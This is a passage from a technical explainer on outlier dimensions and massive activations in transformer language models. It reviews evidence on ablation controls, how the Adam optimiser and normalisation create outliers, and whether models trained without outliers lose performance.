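Mean ablation sets a dimension to its average value instead of to zero, as zero ablation does, and the difference matters most for outliers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven models. In the five whose average activations were close to zero, the performance drops under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

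The choice of which values to average also matters. If a dimension is 2,500 at the first token and near zero at the next 999, its average over all tokens is 2.5, and replacing the spike with 2.5 is practically the same as deleting it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each position in the text, which solves the problem for spikes at the first token. Spikes at the first full stop need their own average, because the full stop's position varies.

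**Random changes of equal size** help to separate the effect of a dimension's content from the effect of the disturbance's size. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions moves the vector much less. Zeroing more may not be enough, because matching one entry of 60 would take 40,000 entries of 0.3, which is more than most models have. Adding a random vector of length 60 is easier. Nguyen and colleagues used random vectors of the same length as their negation directions. These typically never added a negation, and removed one in at most 8% of cases. This control was demanding in Gemma-3-4B, because the real direction has only about a third of its length in ordinary coordinates. The random vectors disturbed those coordinates about three times as much but still had little effect on negation.

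**Off-target tasks** show whether the harm is specific. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose a simple measure, the specificity gap:

gap = (accuracy lost on task A without the parts chosen for A) − (average accuracy lost on A without the parts chosen for other tasks).

They applied it to attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, not outlier dimensions, across six tasks and five models. Removing the parts chosen for a task usually did more harm than removing random parts of the same kind and number, so with that control alone the chosen parts would have seemed specific to the task. But removing the parts chosen for an unrelated task did nearly as much damage, and the specificity gap was only 0.7 points with one method of choosing the parts and 5.4 with another. In contrast, removing individual feed-forward neurons hurt performance on a task far more when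 the neurons had been chosen for that task than when they had been chosen for an unrelated one.

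## Can a model be trained without outlier dimensions, and does it lose anything?

Even with good controls, removing an outlier from a trained model changes a value that later layers have learned to use. Training a model that never develops outliers avoids this problem. If such a model predicts text and answers questions as well as an ordinary one, then models don't need outlier dimensions to encode concepts. This doesn't prove that outliers in ordinary models encode no concepts, because an ordinary model could still use them to store information that the outlier-free model stores elsewhere.

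### Why no coordinate should stand out

Rotating the residual stream need not change a model's outputs, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer some coordinates over others. If *R* is a rotation, so that *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix, a layer that used to compute *Wh* gets the same result from *Rh* by using the matrix *WR*ᵀ:

(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *Wh*.

A layer that used to add *o* to the stream now adds *Ro*. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. (If it has a separate gain for each dimension, one can first move the gains into the next layer's weights.)

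In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6. They first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate depend on the choice of coordinates. When they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that uses one scale for all coordinates, performance stayed the same and the tails of the activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

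Rounding error was another possible cause of outlier dimensions. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a very large one, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both matched the ordinary model's loss, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3.

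The model with a single shared rotation still had outliers, but only in the rotated coordinates in which its layers computed. With separate rotations, only small tails remained, even in the rotated coordinates. Outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers use the same coordinates. That left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause.

### How an optimiser can favour coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, of its gradient, and *v*, of its squared gradient. It changes the weight by

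−*η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *ε* a small constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient.

Adam's step depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, while SGD's does not. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so it moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1) if we ignore the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 7.0 and 7.1, and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.4, 0), so Adam now moves only the first weight.

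A 2024 forum experiment compared Adam and SGD on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD model, which had no outliers, reached the same loss as the Adam model but needed about 16 times as many steps.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that activation kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's update separately) and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was the worst at predicting text, so they designed an optimiser that rotates the gradients before applying Adam's formula. This optimiser, combined with a change to attention that removes attention sinks, lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, and they report no loss of performance. The attention change alone did not remove the outliers.

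Adam alone isn't enough to produce extreme outliers, however. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) kept Adam but removed the usual normalisation layers, adding other controls to keep training stable. In models with 7 billion parameters, peak kurtosis was below 10, compared with over 600 in the standard design, and the loss was about the same. (Kurtosis here equals 1 when all dimensions are the same size.) These models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, but a comparison at 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens gave a similar result. Keeping normalisation and changing the optimiser also worked. In a 125-million-parameter model, an optimiser called SOAP, which applies Adam in rotated coordinates, cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. SOAP also learns faster per step, so the reduction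 in outliers may not explain the better perplexity. He, Noci and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from combining normalisation with optimisers like Adam.

They also found that outliers were largest where tokens looked most alike. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, was also the one where the vectors for different tokens were most similar, with an average correlation above 0.8. Part of the reason is algebraic. For *n* vectors of *d* entries, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1,

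*n*²*d* · kurtosis + Σ(*i* ≠ *j*) *Fᵢⱼ*² = Σ *Tₐᵦ*²,

where *Fᵢⱼ* is the dot product between two dimensions' values over all tokens, and *Tₐᵦ* is the dot product between two tokens' vectors. When tokens become more alike, the right-hand side grows, and kurtosis can grow with it. A large shared constant would have this effect, whereas a dimension that marked a concept would make tokens with and without the concept less alike.

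### Larger models and longer training

*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, by Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, tested whether outliers come with model size, as Dettmers and colleagues had suggested. It compared 6-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training settings, measuring how much performance fell when weights and activations were stored in 8 bits. Raising weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the drop from 1.36% to 0.09%. The drop was also much smaller after training in bf16 than in fp16. Both are 16-bit number formats, but bf16 has a wider range. On three tests, the paper's 52-billion-parameter model lost 0.01% in 8 bits, while the similarly sized OPT-66B lost about 42%.

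A model's size alone therefore doesn't make it hard to compress. The evidence about outlier dimensions is less direct, because none of the outlier counts Ahmadian and colleagues tried clearly tracked the damage from compression. They trained all their models with a version of Adam, yet none had dimensions that met Dettmers and colleagues' criterion, so Adam doesn't always produce such outliers.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison, between two 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens each. One was trained in the standard way and the other with three changes. The first change was to replace Adam with Muon for most weights. Muon writes the gradient matrix as *UΣV*ᵀ and updates the weights along *UV*ᵀ, so rotating the coordinates rotates the update with them.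 The second was to give each normaliser a single gain, and the third was to add a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any large values that arise there.

In trial runs on 100 billion tokens, the standard model had an excess kurtosis of 1,819. Muon alone lowered it only to 1,575, and adding just one of the other changes still left it at 67 or 703. With all three it was 0.04. Average scores on ten tests were practically equal, at 41.5% for the standard model and 41.4% for the one without outliers. After a trillion tokens, a small gap had appeared:

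| Test | Standard model | Model without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Average of all ten tests | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Average with 4-bit weights and activations | 26.5% | 35.7% |

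The model without outliers did worse on nine of the ten tests, so its training method may have slightly hurt performance. Park and colleagues changed the optimiser, its learning rate and parts of the architecture together, and trained each model only once, so we can't attribute the gap to the missing outliers. The drops are spread over many tasks, and most are small. If outlier dimensions were the only place a model could store important concepts, training without them should have lowered scores far more.

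### Evidence that the large values do a job

Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. In some runs, they cut outliers off by capping every value in the residual stream. In others, they gave the model a direct way to rescale the rest of the vector, which is what they think outliers do, to try to prevent outliers from forming.

| Training set-up | Largest activation | Final loss |
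|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Capped at 100 or 10 | – | Training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned scale before each normaliser | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after each normaliser | 430 | 1.951 |

Gated attention lets the model reduce an attention layer's output directly. A standard model cannot train with values capped at 100, but a gated model can train with a cap of 10 and still outperform the uncapped standard model. The cap raises the gated model's loss by 0.003, so large values still helped slightly. Adding a gate after each normaliser gives the lowest loss in the table and much smaller outliers. The learned scale instead lets the model enlarge a value just before normalisation, rather than storing it at that size.

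Some released models use similar methods. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and the largest residual value Qiu and colleagues found in it was only 38.5. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with learned attention sinks, has no massive activations. Both models still have dimensions that are larger than the others at most tokens, so removing massive activations doesn't necessarily remove outlier dimensions.

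*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues more strongly that the values have a function. Massive activations might arise because the residual stream has to serve both as scratch space and as the place where the final answer accumulates. Vemula gave models a separate stream for each job. Layers could write to and erase from the first, but could only add to the second, which alone produced the output by the end of training. If the double role caused massive activations, the second stream should have stayed free of them.

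The table covers 290-million-parameter models with similar perplexities. The first column of numbers compares the largest dimension with the median one. The second divides that dimension's size at the first token by its average size over all tokens, so 1 means its size at the first token is average.

| Model | Largest dimension compared with median | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3× | 1.01 |
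| Queries and keys normalised | 6.8× | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0× | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3× | 4.69 |

An outlier concentrated on the first token appeared in the protected stream, and penalising additions made it more concentrated. Vemula takes this as a sign that the model relies on the feature and rebuilds it wherever it produces its answer.

A simpler explanation is that the outlier was copied from the scratch stream, because the protected stream receives its content through a learned map that starts out as an exact copy, and the outlier is in dimension 22 in both. The comparison model is also unusual, because its largest dimension was not concentrated on the first token to begin with (a concentration of 1.01). The model with normalised queries and keys did about as well with hardly any first-token concentration, which is evidence against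 the feature being necessary. Vemula used the same optimiser throughout, so the experiment tests whether the stream's double role causes outliers, not whether Adam does. Each model was trained only once.

### How a few coordinates take over

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, traced these activations through training, using their own 51-million-parameter model and saved versions of Pythia. The coordinates that end up largest depend on the random seed. In three training runs of Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first; 110, 345 and 27 in the second; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final top three were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

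Within a run, the same three coordinates were largest in ten unrelated passages. This is more relevant to whether they encode concepts than the change of coordinates between seeds. That change isn't evidence against their encoding concepts, since a network could store gender in a different coordinate each time it is trained.

The study also suggests how Adam sustains the large values. The weights that write to a coordinate grow if the push from the training loss outweighs weight decay. For the large coordinates in Pythia-410M, the raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. Adam raised the push above 0.01 by dividing the small but steady gradient by its typical size. For randomly chosen coordinates, the push stayed near zero.

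Weight decay limits the growth of massive activations. When McClendon and colleagues continued training their small model from near its peak, the median activation kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√*λ*, where *λ* is the decay coefficient, so quadrupling *λ* roughly halves the peak. This fits the finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that models trained with more weight decay are easier to compress.

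Later in training, the large values concentrate in fewer coordinates. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. These coordinates are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of them lowered the average share of attention going to the first token by at most 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08.

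One possible benefit of a large value appears only during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients add up there, and normalisation divides that gradient by the root-mean-square of the sink's vector. A longer vector therefore limits the size of updates to the sink. This effect depends on the vector's total length, regardless of which coordinates supply it. In the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights that write to the largest coordinate, then separately enlarged the top 16 coordinates together to lengthen the vector by the same amount. Further training removed 73% of the excess length in the first case and 71% in the second.

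### A large vector without a large coordinate

These experiments support the claim that models benefit from something large and steady, whether to anchor attention, rescale other values or limit gradients, but they give little evidence that it has to sit in one coordinate. A rotation could spread it over many coordinates without changing the model's output. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, which together have a length of 2,968. A random rotation would spread this length over all 4,096 coordinates, giving each a typical size of 2,968/64, or about 46. No coordinate would then meet Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation, though the vector would be just as long.

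*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses such rotations to compress trained models. Its 4-bit version of LLaMA2-70B keeps 99% of the original's zero-shot accuracy, and perplexity rises by at most 0.47. If an outlier dimension had encoded a concept, the rotated model would still encode it along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates, so the symmetry argument counts only against special coordinates, not special directions.

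*S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to compress, argues that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of the optimiser, partly because outliers disappear without loss of performance when training uses rotated coordinates. But that result shows only that the large values don't have to be concentrated in individual coordinates. Low kurtosis doesn't rule out a long activation vector, because one spread evenly over 4,096 entries also has a kurtosis of about 3.

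A vector's length is a better measure because rotation doesn't change it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that switching from Adam to SGD removed the peaks in the length of residual vectors but left the attention sinks, which fits earlier evidence that sinks don't need massive activations. Park and colleagues also found sinks in their model without outliers. In the attention heads that formed these sinks, the large query and key values were spread over many coordinates, whereas in the standard model they were concentrated in a few. Comparing the length of the first token's residual vector in the two models would show whether the new training method removed the large signal or only spread it over more coordinates.
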